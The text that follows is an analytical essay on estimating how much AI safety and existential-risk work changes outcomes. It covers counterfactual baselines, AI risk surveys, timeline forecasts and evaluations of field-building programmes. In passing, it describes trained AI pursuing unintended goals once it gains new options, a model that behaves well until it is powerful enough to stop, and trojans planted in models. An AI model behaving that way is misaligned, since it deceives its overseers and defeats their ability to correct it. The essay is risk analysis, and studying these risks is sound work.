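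Thorstad also criticises an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable figures, this costs about $0.125 per year of life saved, but they left out every other existential risk. When Thorstad assumes a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. When he also assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, it rises to $250. Global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100, so the spending goes from far cheaper than these charities to more than twice as expensive.

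These are good criticisms of papers that don't state their baselines, but "mistake" is too strong if it implies that the low values are correct. Suppose the total risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. Then Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme costs about $0.20 per year of life, close to their original figure, even if it works only this century. The $250 figure depends on Thorstad's assumption that a 20% risk will continue indefinitely.

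His third objection is that longtermists often estimate the number of future people by multiplying how many the Earth could support by how long it will be habitable, even though birth rates have been falling for decades. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. William MacAskill's figure for a population that stays at ten billion is over a million times higher.

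This objection would still apply in a time of perils. At ten billion lives a century, 30 billion people are three centuries' worth. Raising the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points would then gain 0.006 centuries' worth of lives, even if all later risk were zero. But assuming that fertility will stay at one level for many centuries is bold. A modest chance that fertility recovers would raise the expected value enormously, just as a modest chance of a time of perils does. Thorstad himself notes that populations of digital minds might grow quite differently.

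### Later events that wipe out an effect

Later events can cancel the long-run effect of a successful project. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. He supposes that, from then on, "exogenous nullifying events" may make it irrelevant whether the research succeeded.

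Some of these events are negative, such as a later war that destroys the civilisation the research saved. Others are positive. If humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, in which case the loss would not have been permanent. A project therefore has a lasting effect only if both the good state it brings about and the bad state that would have existed without it persist. Positive events are a long-run counterpart of replaceability, because something else would eventually have replaced what was lost.

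Let D be the increase in the chance of survival, V(t) the value of civilisation each year, and λ the yearly rate of nullifying events. The expected gain is

D × ∫ V(t) × e^(−λt) dt.

If V is constant, this equals D × V/λ, as if the effect lasted 1/λ years. But in Tarsney's main model, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The region it can reach grows as the cube of time, so halving λ makes the gain about sixteen times as large.

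According to Thorstad, the research does better than the health programmes if extinction is the only nullifying event and its risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on to the next, some five light-years away, the risk has to be below about 0.145% a century. This assumption about the pace of space settlement lowers the threshold by a factor of nine, which is a good reason not to rely on any single run of such a model.

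Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Not everyone is willing to base decisions on those.

### Changes other than survival

Safety work may also change how good the future is, or how soon it arrives. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots humanity's value at each moment as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and an intervention is worth the area it adds compared with the default curve. He studies four simple changes. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, while a speed-up compresses it, so that everything happens faster from now on. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by a fixed proportion.

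The table compares them for a hypothetical million-year future whose value per year is 1 unit now, 10 at the end, and 8 on average. It uses Ord's formulas and adds a 1% proportional increase in the chance of surviving the near future, for example from 80% to 80.8%.

| Change to the default curve | Humanity's end date stays fixed | The end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +9 | −1 |
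| Speed-up of 1% | +19,800 | −79,200 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | +10,000 | does not apply |
| Enhancement of 1% | +80,000 | does not apply |
| Survival 1% more likely | +80,000 | does not apply |

The right-hand column covers futures in which humanity's own progress causes its end, for example through a dangerous technology. In these futures, faster progress means less time at every stage. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that we know too little about how progress affects the end date to assume that advancing it is good. Delaying progress has the opposite effect to advancing it, so a delay is beneficial on the right-hand baseline and harmful on the other.

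The projects in the table differ in difficulty. Ord thinks advancing everything by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive.

Ord also warns that many apparently permanent changes would have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought it forward instead of permanently speeding up history. A scientific discovery that someone else would have made later is likewise not a true gain. Ord says this objection applies less to reducing existential risk, because extinction is irreversible by definition. Irreversibility does mean that nobody could have repaired the damage later, but somebody else might still have prevented it.

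*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) addresses this question in its formula for the value of an action, which multiplies three factors. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long the state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed without the action.

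A safety law that does 2 units of good a year for 50 years does 100 units in total. If nobody else would ever have passed it, its contingency is 100% and the campaign for it is worth all 100 units. If another government would have passed it ten years later, and it would have ended at the same time, its contingency is 10/50, or 20%, and the campaign is worth 20 units. An analyst who thinks these two baselines are equally likely should use a contingency of 60%, which makes the campaign worth 60 units.

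MacAskill and colleagues present their framework as a useful heuristic and say that other methods may suit some decisions better. One limitation is that an average doesn't show when the benefit occurs. If the law matters only because it prevents a disaster in its third year, a campaign that brings it forward by ten years produces all of the benefit, even though contingency is only 20%.

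## What do forecasters expect to happen with AI by default?

To estimate how far a project lowers the risk from AI, an analyst needs a baseline risk and a date by which powerful AI will arrive. Most analysts take these from a book, a survey or a group of forecasters. Published risk estimates range from below 1% to nearly 100%. Much of this spread is real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because forecasters answer different questions, and some of them already allow for future safety work while others don't.

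### Four views of the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. Developers train models instead of designing them, so they cannot choose what goals a model ends up with. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, but they may lead to different behaviour once the AI has options it never had before. Almost any of these goals would give the AI a use for the resources that people need to live. Humanity would also have to succeed at the first attempt, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

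On this default, the baseline risk is close to 100% and most current alignment research removes almost none of it. The valuable interventions are those that stop anyone from building such a system, above all an international ban. Whether this default is right depends mainly on how much developers can learn from weaker models. If weaker models fail harmlessly in the same ways a superintelligence would fail, developers get many attempts at alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can test a method on an AI able to overpower humanity until such an AI exists. Their argument is a good reason to expect some nasty surprises, but it doesn't establish that one of them will be fatal.

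Other people think disaster is a serious but avoidable danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never defines "unaligned" precisely, so it isn't clear which AI disasters the figure covers. A few years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave reasons to revise the figure both down and up. The risk could be lower because language models are trained on so much human writing that they have ample information about human values, and the remaining problem is making those values guide what the models do. It could be higher because the largest companies on Earth had joined the race to build AI, which increases the pressure to cut corners. If Ord's default is right, alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities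 and agreements to slow the race can all have a large impact.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, and that the later steps are slow, especially where errors could do serious harm. If they are right, society would have time for ordinary remedies such as liability, security defences and rules for particular uses. Research on controlling a superintelligence would prevent little harm, and restricting who may build AI could cause harm by concentrating power.

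Fast progress in AI capabilities does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since their argument is mainly about adoption. Adoption inside AI companies is harder to reconcile with their argument, because a company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt them or regulators to approve them.

In the most optimistic view of the default, companies will pay for a good deal of safety work without outside encouragement, because customers avoid models that lie to them or delete their files. Much of what safety organisations do would then probably get done without them. This argument is convincing for failures that customers can see, but much less so for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. Companies also have too little commercial incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since much of the harm would fall on people other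 than their own customers. So even people who hold this view have reason to value liability laws and research on hidden failures.

### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 people took part over four months. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning, but the two groups' forecasts ended up almost as far apart as they had started.

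In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues answered a survey that included questions on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included questions about catastrophe under two scenarios, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

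| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
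| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The AI researchers gave a higher median probability to humans losing control of AI and being wiped out or disempowered as a result than to AI wiping out or disempowering humans in any way. One person could not consistently believe both, but different researchers answered the two questions, and the mention of losing control presumably brought a vivid scenario to mind. An analyst who uses one median rather than the other as the baseline risk therefore doubles or halves every later impact estimate because of the wording alone.

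Choosing the median over the mean matters even more. For the broader question, the mean was about 16%, three times the median. The mean suits anyone who wants to give each respondent equal weight, but it depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median shows.

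In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasters put the risk eight percentage points lower in the slow scenario, but slowing AI down might not reduce it by that much, because the scenarios may differ in more than speed. Rapid progress might, for instance, show that capable AI is easy to build, so that more people could misuse it. A policy that slowed the leading companies would not make AI harder to build.

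*Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the panel, originally gave the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%. The institute had instead asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. Someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

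### Does the forecast already include safety work?

*The Precipice* explains that Ord's 1 in 10 allows for a serious response as the dangers grow, and that business as usual would mean substantially higher risks. The book likens Ord's 1 in 6 for all existential risks together to Russian roulette with one bullet. Ord thinks humanity was heading for a game with two bullets but will probably remove one before pulling the trigger.

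In the earlier example, the forecaster's 10% already includes the effect of safety work, which halves a risk of 20%, so the field as a whole reduces the risk by ten percentage points. An analyst who mistakes the 10% for the risk without safety work would halve it again and credit the field with only five.

The opposite mistake is to use the no-further-effort forecast for a small project, which overstates the project's impact. If a project removes 1% of whatever risk remains, multiplying by the no-further-effort figure of 20% gives a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. But other people's work will have halved the risk anyway, so the project removes only about 0.1 points. The effort-inclusive estimate is therefore better for a single small project. It still needs correcting if the forecaster assumed the project would happen, because the risk without a project that removes a fraction f of it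 would be 10%/(1 − f). When f is 1%, this is 10.1%, a negligible difference. For a large programme with an f of 30%, the risk without it would be 14.3%, so the programme removes 4.3 points rather than the 3 points given by multiplying 10% by 30%.

These errors grow when a funder adds up several claims. Suppose ten projects each cut the risk by the same proportion and together bring it from 20% to 10%, a drop of ten percentage points. Each project removes about 1.3 points compared with a world where none of the others exists, so the ten claims add up to about 13 points. If the baseline instead assumes that the other nine go ahead, each removes about 0.7 points, for a total of about 7.

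An effort-inclusive estimate can also be an average over very different responses. An estimate of 10% might combine a 70% chance that governments respond seriously, leaving a risk of 4%, with a 30% chance that they don't, leaving a risk of 24%. A campaign that raises the chance of a serious response from 70% to 71% would then lower the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the risk were 10% whatever governments did, the same campaign would not lower it. The overall estimate is 10% in both cases, so anyone assessing such a campaign needs the forecaster's two conditional estimates.

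Most survey questions leave respondents to decide how much safety effort to assume. The LEAP figures probably include quite a lot. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures before a tenth of humanity died, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, by contrast, applies only if people build superintelligence with present methods. Comparing it with Ord's 1 in 10 therefore exaggerates the disagreement, although much of it would remain if they all answered the same question.

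Low risk estimates that already account for future safety work are easy to misuse in policy debates. If a minister reads that the risk is only 2% and cuts the safety budget, the 2% no longer applies, because it depended on somebody doing that work.

Ord distinguishes risks that people have lowered from risks that turned out to have been lower all along. Action on climate change, for example, has reduced expected carbon emissions compared with business as usual, and scientists have found that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon is less likely than they had feared. Both lowered Ord's estimate of the risk, but only the first came from action to reduce it. If surveys showed AI risk falling from 10% to 5% over five years, safety organisations could not claim credit for the drop without showing that their work had caused it.

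### How expected dates moved in 2025 and 2026

When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, one of its members, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for AI that could replace human programmers. By the beginning of 2026, Lifland's median for a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Lifland's median for this milestone from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028.

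The largest change in forecasts came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR, which evaluates AI models, had studied how fast research is moving at Anthropic, and that study was the main reason for the change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards shorter timelines.

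Forecasts of dates, like forecasts of risk, can include or exclude future policy. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, the group admitted that it had not made clear which its forecasts did. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

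Suppose an AI milestone would arrive in 2028 at the fastest feasible pace, but expected regulation would delay it to 2029. A new law then delays it to 2030. Anyone who measures the law's effect from the 2028 forecast will credit it with a two-year delay, although the expected regulation would have caused one year of that delay anyway.

LEAP's experts expect much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that their median year for artificial general intelligence was 2050 in a survey from April and May. The survey defines this as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the 2050 date is conditional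 on that happening. Combining the median answers gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

Little of the gap between the two groups comes from definitions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which is a higher bar for ability than LEAP's. Their assumption of no deliberate slowdown explains some of the difference, and LEAP's panellists answered before the METR study came out. The rest is disagreement about AI. If a project will finish at the start of 2028 and be useless once AI has passed that milestone, Lifland and colleagues would discount its benefit by 35–65%, while a typical LEAP expert would hardly discount it.

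### What happens to estimates built on the older trend

Many analysts avoid choosing between forecasters by extending a measured trend. The best-known is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes about half the time. METR originally estimated that this doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, models released since 2024 suggest a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

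At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Reaching a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, requires about five more doublings, which would take almost three years at the old rate and 18 months at the new one. A team that needs two years to develop safeguards for month-long tasks would therefore finish almost a year early at the old rate, but six months late at the new one.

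The newer trend is hard to measure. By March METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for the latest model, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite contains few very long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

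Pretraining loss has departed even further from its older trend. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

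How an analyst should use this depends on why the rate changed. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent fall is partly a one-off, and the average rate since late 2022, roughly 0.047 a year, may be a better guide than either line. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability appears once the loss has fallen by 0.11 from its level in February 2026, and that a team started work that month on a safeguard that takes two years to develop.

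| Assumed trend | Fall in loss per year | Danger arrives after | The safeguard is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 5 years | 3 years early |
| Average since late 2022 | 0.047 | 2.3 years | 4 months early |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 8 months | 16 months late |

The sevenfold ratio between the two lines overstates how much AI as a whole has accelerated, because the old line understated progress before 2026. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure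 of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved greatly by other means.

Other measures put the change at a different time or do not show it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain why two broad capability indices show no break to match the one in the loss. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but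 OpenAI concedes that its test sample was small. An analyst should choose the measure closest to the danger the project addresses and calculate the result under both the old and the new trend.

Faster progress can make a project more valuable, because it raises the baseline risk as well as bringing the date forward. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one. Suppose a project would remove the same share of the risk in either world, and would certainly be ready in time in the slow one. It is worth more in the rapid world if it has more than a 20% chance of being ready in time there. Someone who updates the date in an old estimate but not the risk may therefore abandon a project that has become more valuable.

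## How much AI safety work would have been done anyway?

Forecasts can provide a baseline risk and a date, but a project's impact also depends on q, the chance that others would have done the same work anyway. Few people have tried to measure q. Most analysts either rely on what participants say they would have done or guess.

### Guessing what participants would have done

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building organisation, published models that compare programmes that draw people into AI safety research. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). A year on a topic that CAIS considers ten times as relevant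 counts as ten. A professor's year also counts as ten, and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts as a tenth. For each programme, CAIS estimates how many research years the participants will produce with it, subtracts what they would produce without it, and divides by the cost.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
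| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition on trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Benchmark: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
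| Benchmark: fund a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

(Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model.)

The social comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. Its 150 research years come from about 300 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. CAIS starts by assuming that each attendee moves 1% of a 60-year career from irrelevant research to adversarial robustness, which gives about 180 research years. Weighting the attendees by seniority raises this to 400, because many were professors. CAIS then replaces the 1% with its own estimate of how far their research shifts, which raises the total to 2,100. Adjusting for lower productivity at some ages, people who leave AI, and a 20% annual discount on later research reduces the total to 150.

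The counterfactual baseline affects the estimate of how much the social shifts attendees' research. A reader of the code found that CAIS rates the relevance of the average attendee's research at 0.206 without the social and 0.2574 with it, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. The reader was surprised that a social could add half a research year per attendee. CAIS had asked people with experience of these programmes what participants worked on before and after, and admitted that this method was not robust.

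If news about AI would have drawn some attendees towards safety anyway, the rating without the social should be higher than 0.206. Here is how the result changes as that rating rises and everything else stays the same.

| Relevance without the social | Share of the shift that would have happened anyway | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.206 | None | 150 | 29,000 |
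| 0.232 | Half | 75 | 14,000 |
| 0.252 | Nine tenths | 15 | 2,900 |
| 0.2574 | All | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline by 22%, from 0.206 to 0.252, removes nine tenths of the social's estimated impact. It would still look better than any other programme except the workshop, because it cost only about $15 per person. It would fall below the funded scientist only if more than 99% of the shift would have happened anyway. This is only limited reassurance, because no feasible survey could distinguish the remaining 1% of the shift from no shift.

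A programme may be responsible for very little of its participants' later work, as the prize competition shows. CAIS assumes that half of the researchers who entered would have worked on relevant trojans research anyway. It rates their later work at 5.05 without the competition and 5.15 with it, a difference of 0.10. Crediting the competition with all of that later work would therefore overstate its lasting effect about fifty times.

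Timing matters more for the Atlas Fellowship. Before the last stage of the calculation, it gains 3,100 research years, more than the social, but only 43 remain afterwards because its students are so far from starting research. The discount rate partly reflects a claim about replaceability, because CAIS argues that a new topic has few researchers at first, so each makes more difference. At a discount rate of 20% a year, one research year now is worth six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks that good safety research needs more advanced models might instead value research 20% more for each year it comes later, which would make one research year now worth only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now.

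Readers also questioned the two benchmarks, which CAIS calls "baseline" programmes. One did not see how paying one scientist for a year could produce 84 research years. CAIS assumes the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 research years before discounting. Another reader could not find the tenfold ability in the published code. Without it, the benchmark drops from 170 to 17 research years per $1 million, slightly below the summer course, whose estimate stays at 19.

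The benchmark also depends on a counterfactual baseline, because CAIS assumes that the scientist would have done nothing relevant to safety without the grant. Yet CAIS assumes that half of the competition's entrants were already studying trojans. If we treat the scientist like the average entrant, the benchmark falls by half, to about 83. A funder could avoid this problem by recruiting someone from an unrelated field, but most people who apply for money to study trojans already want to study them.

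### Gross and net counts

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* tracks the 342 people who were offered places on the organisation's online course in 2022. When they applied, 18 of them were working on AI safety. By 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full-time, an increase of 105. But 85 of those 105 had already written on their application forms that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in AI safety without the course, although the report's conclusion attributes all 20 to it.

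The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 if everyone took up their place.

| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now working on AI safety | 123 | £1,200 |
| Those who were not doing so before the course | 105 | £1,400 |
| Those who had expressed no interest beforehand | 20 | £7,500 |

BlueDot staff looked for signs of safety work on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, which works even for people who ignore surveys. To judge the counterfactual, they compared the plans in each person's January 2022 application with what the person had done since, and read the answers to a January 2024 alumni survey. In effect, they assumed that each person's plans would otherwise have stayed the same. But ChatGPT came out ten months after the applications, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety because of it.

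The figure of 20 could also be too low, because people who say they want to enter a field often don't, and the course may have kept some of the 85 from giving up. Suppose that 6 of the 20 would have joined anyway and that a quarter of the 85 would have dropped out. The course would then have added 14 + 21 = 35 people. BlueDot could have narrowed this range by checking how many of the 108 applicants it turned down entered the field anyway, although they were presumably weaker on average.

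BlueDot says it helped the 85 find suitable roles sooner, and the value of this depends on AI timelines. If each of them started six months earlier, that added about 43 years of work in total. The 20 would contribute 100 years if each had five years in the field before AI took over the research, but only 40 if each had two. With short timelines, helping people start sooner when they would have entered the field anyway may be worth as much as recruiting new ones.

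BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months of a course. This is a gross figure, which does not subtract graduates who would have landed such roles anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* criticises BlueDot for not explaining what an impactful role is or how it arrived at the figure.

MATS asks its alumni about the counterfactual directly, but the answers are hard to use. In the 2024 survey, 78% credited the programme with their publication, a figure that combines those who answered "possibly" and those who answered "probably". MATS did not report how many people gave each answer. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means 75%, the expected share of publications that depended on MATS is between 23% and 59%. Another 10% of respondents said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said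 by one to six months. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The analysis of that survey treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to answer. MATS also asked how the programme had helped. Alumni most often mentioned greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only help one good candidate win a job that another would have taken. Some commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit argue, however, that selecting good people is itself a service, since it saves employers the work of finding them.

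None of these evaluations examines whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If half of BlueDot's 20 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, the course added 10 people rather than 20, unless those other candidates found safety work elsewhere. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close to asking employers about this, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate it hired.

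The broadest evidence comes from a 2023 survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, which asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in 2026 by a member of its staff, reports that 60% listed a programme that Coefficient Giving funded among their top four influences. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey to support the view that the field would have grown much less without such programmes.

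That view is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly. Coefficient Giving found some of its respondents through the programmes it was assessing, and they knew it was running the survey. More importantly, an influence can be among someone's top four without being necessary. Neel Nanda, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, says he had expected to go into finance. He credits a novel, a summer camp, a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours and several internships, and removing any one of these might have changed little.

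The newest evaluations have improved their reporting more than their baselines. ML4Good, which runs training camps, published its impact assessment in 2026 after reading Thomas-Walters's audit. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and adjusts for people who did not reply, but it has no comparison group. Manifund, a funding platform, has published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety. Large funders do more evaluations than they publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS says Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. A contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggests that big grantmakers don't publish because they will get their money either way and would only expose themselves to criticism.

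### What is one more researcher worth?

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania posted a calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student was choosing between AI safety research and starting a business to give away the profits. The calculator estimates how many lives one more early-career researcher can expect to save, then converts that number into an equivalent donation to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Its main inputs are listed below.

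| Input | Default value |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Working years between graduation and artificial general intelligence | 3.6 |
| Research produced, allowing for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years, in a field with about 15,000 |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling of total research | 5% |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done (1 − q) | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
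| Cost of saving a life through donations | $5,400 |

With these values, the career is worth $13.6 million in donations. To match it, the student would have to give away about $5.1 million a year.

The student had attributed the 0.75% probability of catastrophe to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The student could not remember where the lower figure came from and had probably failed to check an AI model's output. The result is roughly proportional to this probability, so the correction multiplies it by about 33.

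| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Donations needed to match the career, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $2.5 million |
| The calculator's default | 0.75% | $5.1 million |
| Experts in the same tournament | 3% | $20 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | $34 million |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | $170 million |

The student's decision is the same in every row, because hardly anyone can give away even $2.5 million a year. But several commenters said the comparison should be with donations to AI safety. The probability of catastrophe would then largely cancel out, and the answer would depend on replaceability and how much research the money could buy.

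The student calls the 30% a judgement call. It is close to the shares of newcomers that course evaluations credit to their programmes, 20 of 105 for BlueDot and 8 of 21 in Holton and Yagudin's middle estimate for AI Safety Camp. But those figures concern whether a person would have entered the field, while the calculator's estimate depends on whether someone else would have filled the job. On that question, the student cites the 1.8-fold yearly growth in applications to MATS, compared with only 1.25-fold growth in the number of working researchers. This seems to support a lower figure, because if applicants multiply faster than jobs, more people compete for each job and a good substitute is easier to find. The student's reading works only if most of the extra applicants are not good enough. Lowering 1 − q from 30% to 5% would reduce the default result from $5.1 million a year to $850,000.

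The estimate also depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because the calculator ends the career then, by default in about 2033. The student will graduate in May 2029, so if AGI arrives before 2028, which Lifland and colleagues consider about as likely as not, the calculator values the career at zero.

One commenter thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested adding a 10% chance that each doubling of research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth. But the commenter believed that much past safety research had been harmful, and if harm is as likely and as large as benefit, the expected value is zero.

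### Did human feedback speed up AI?

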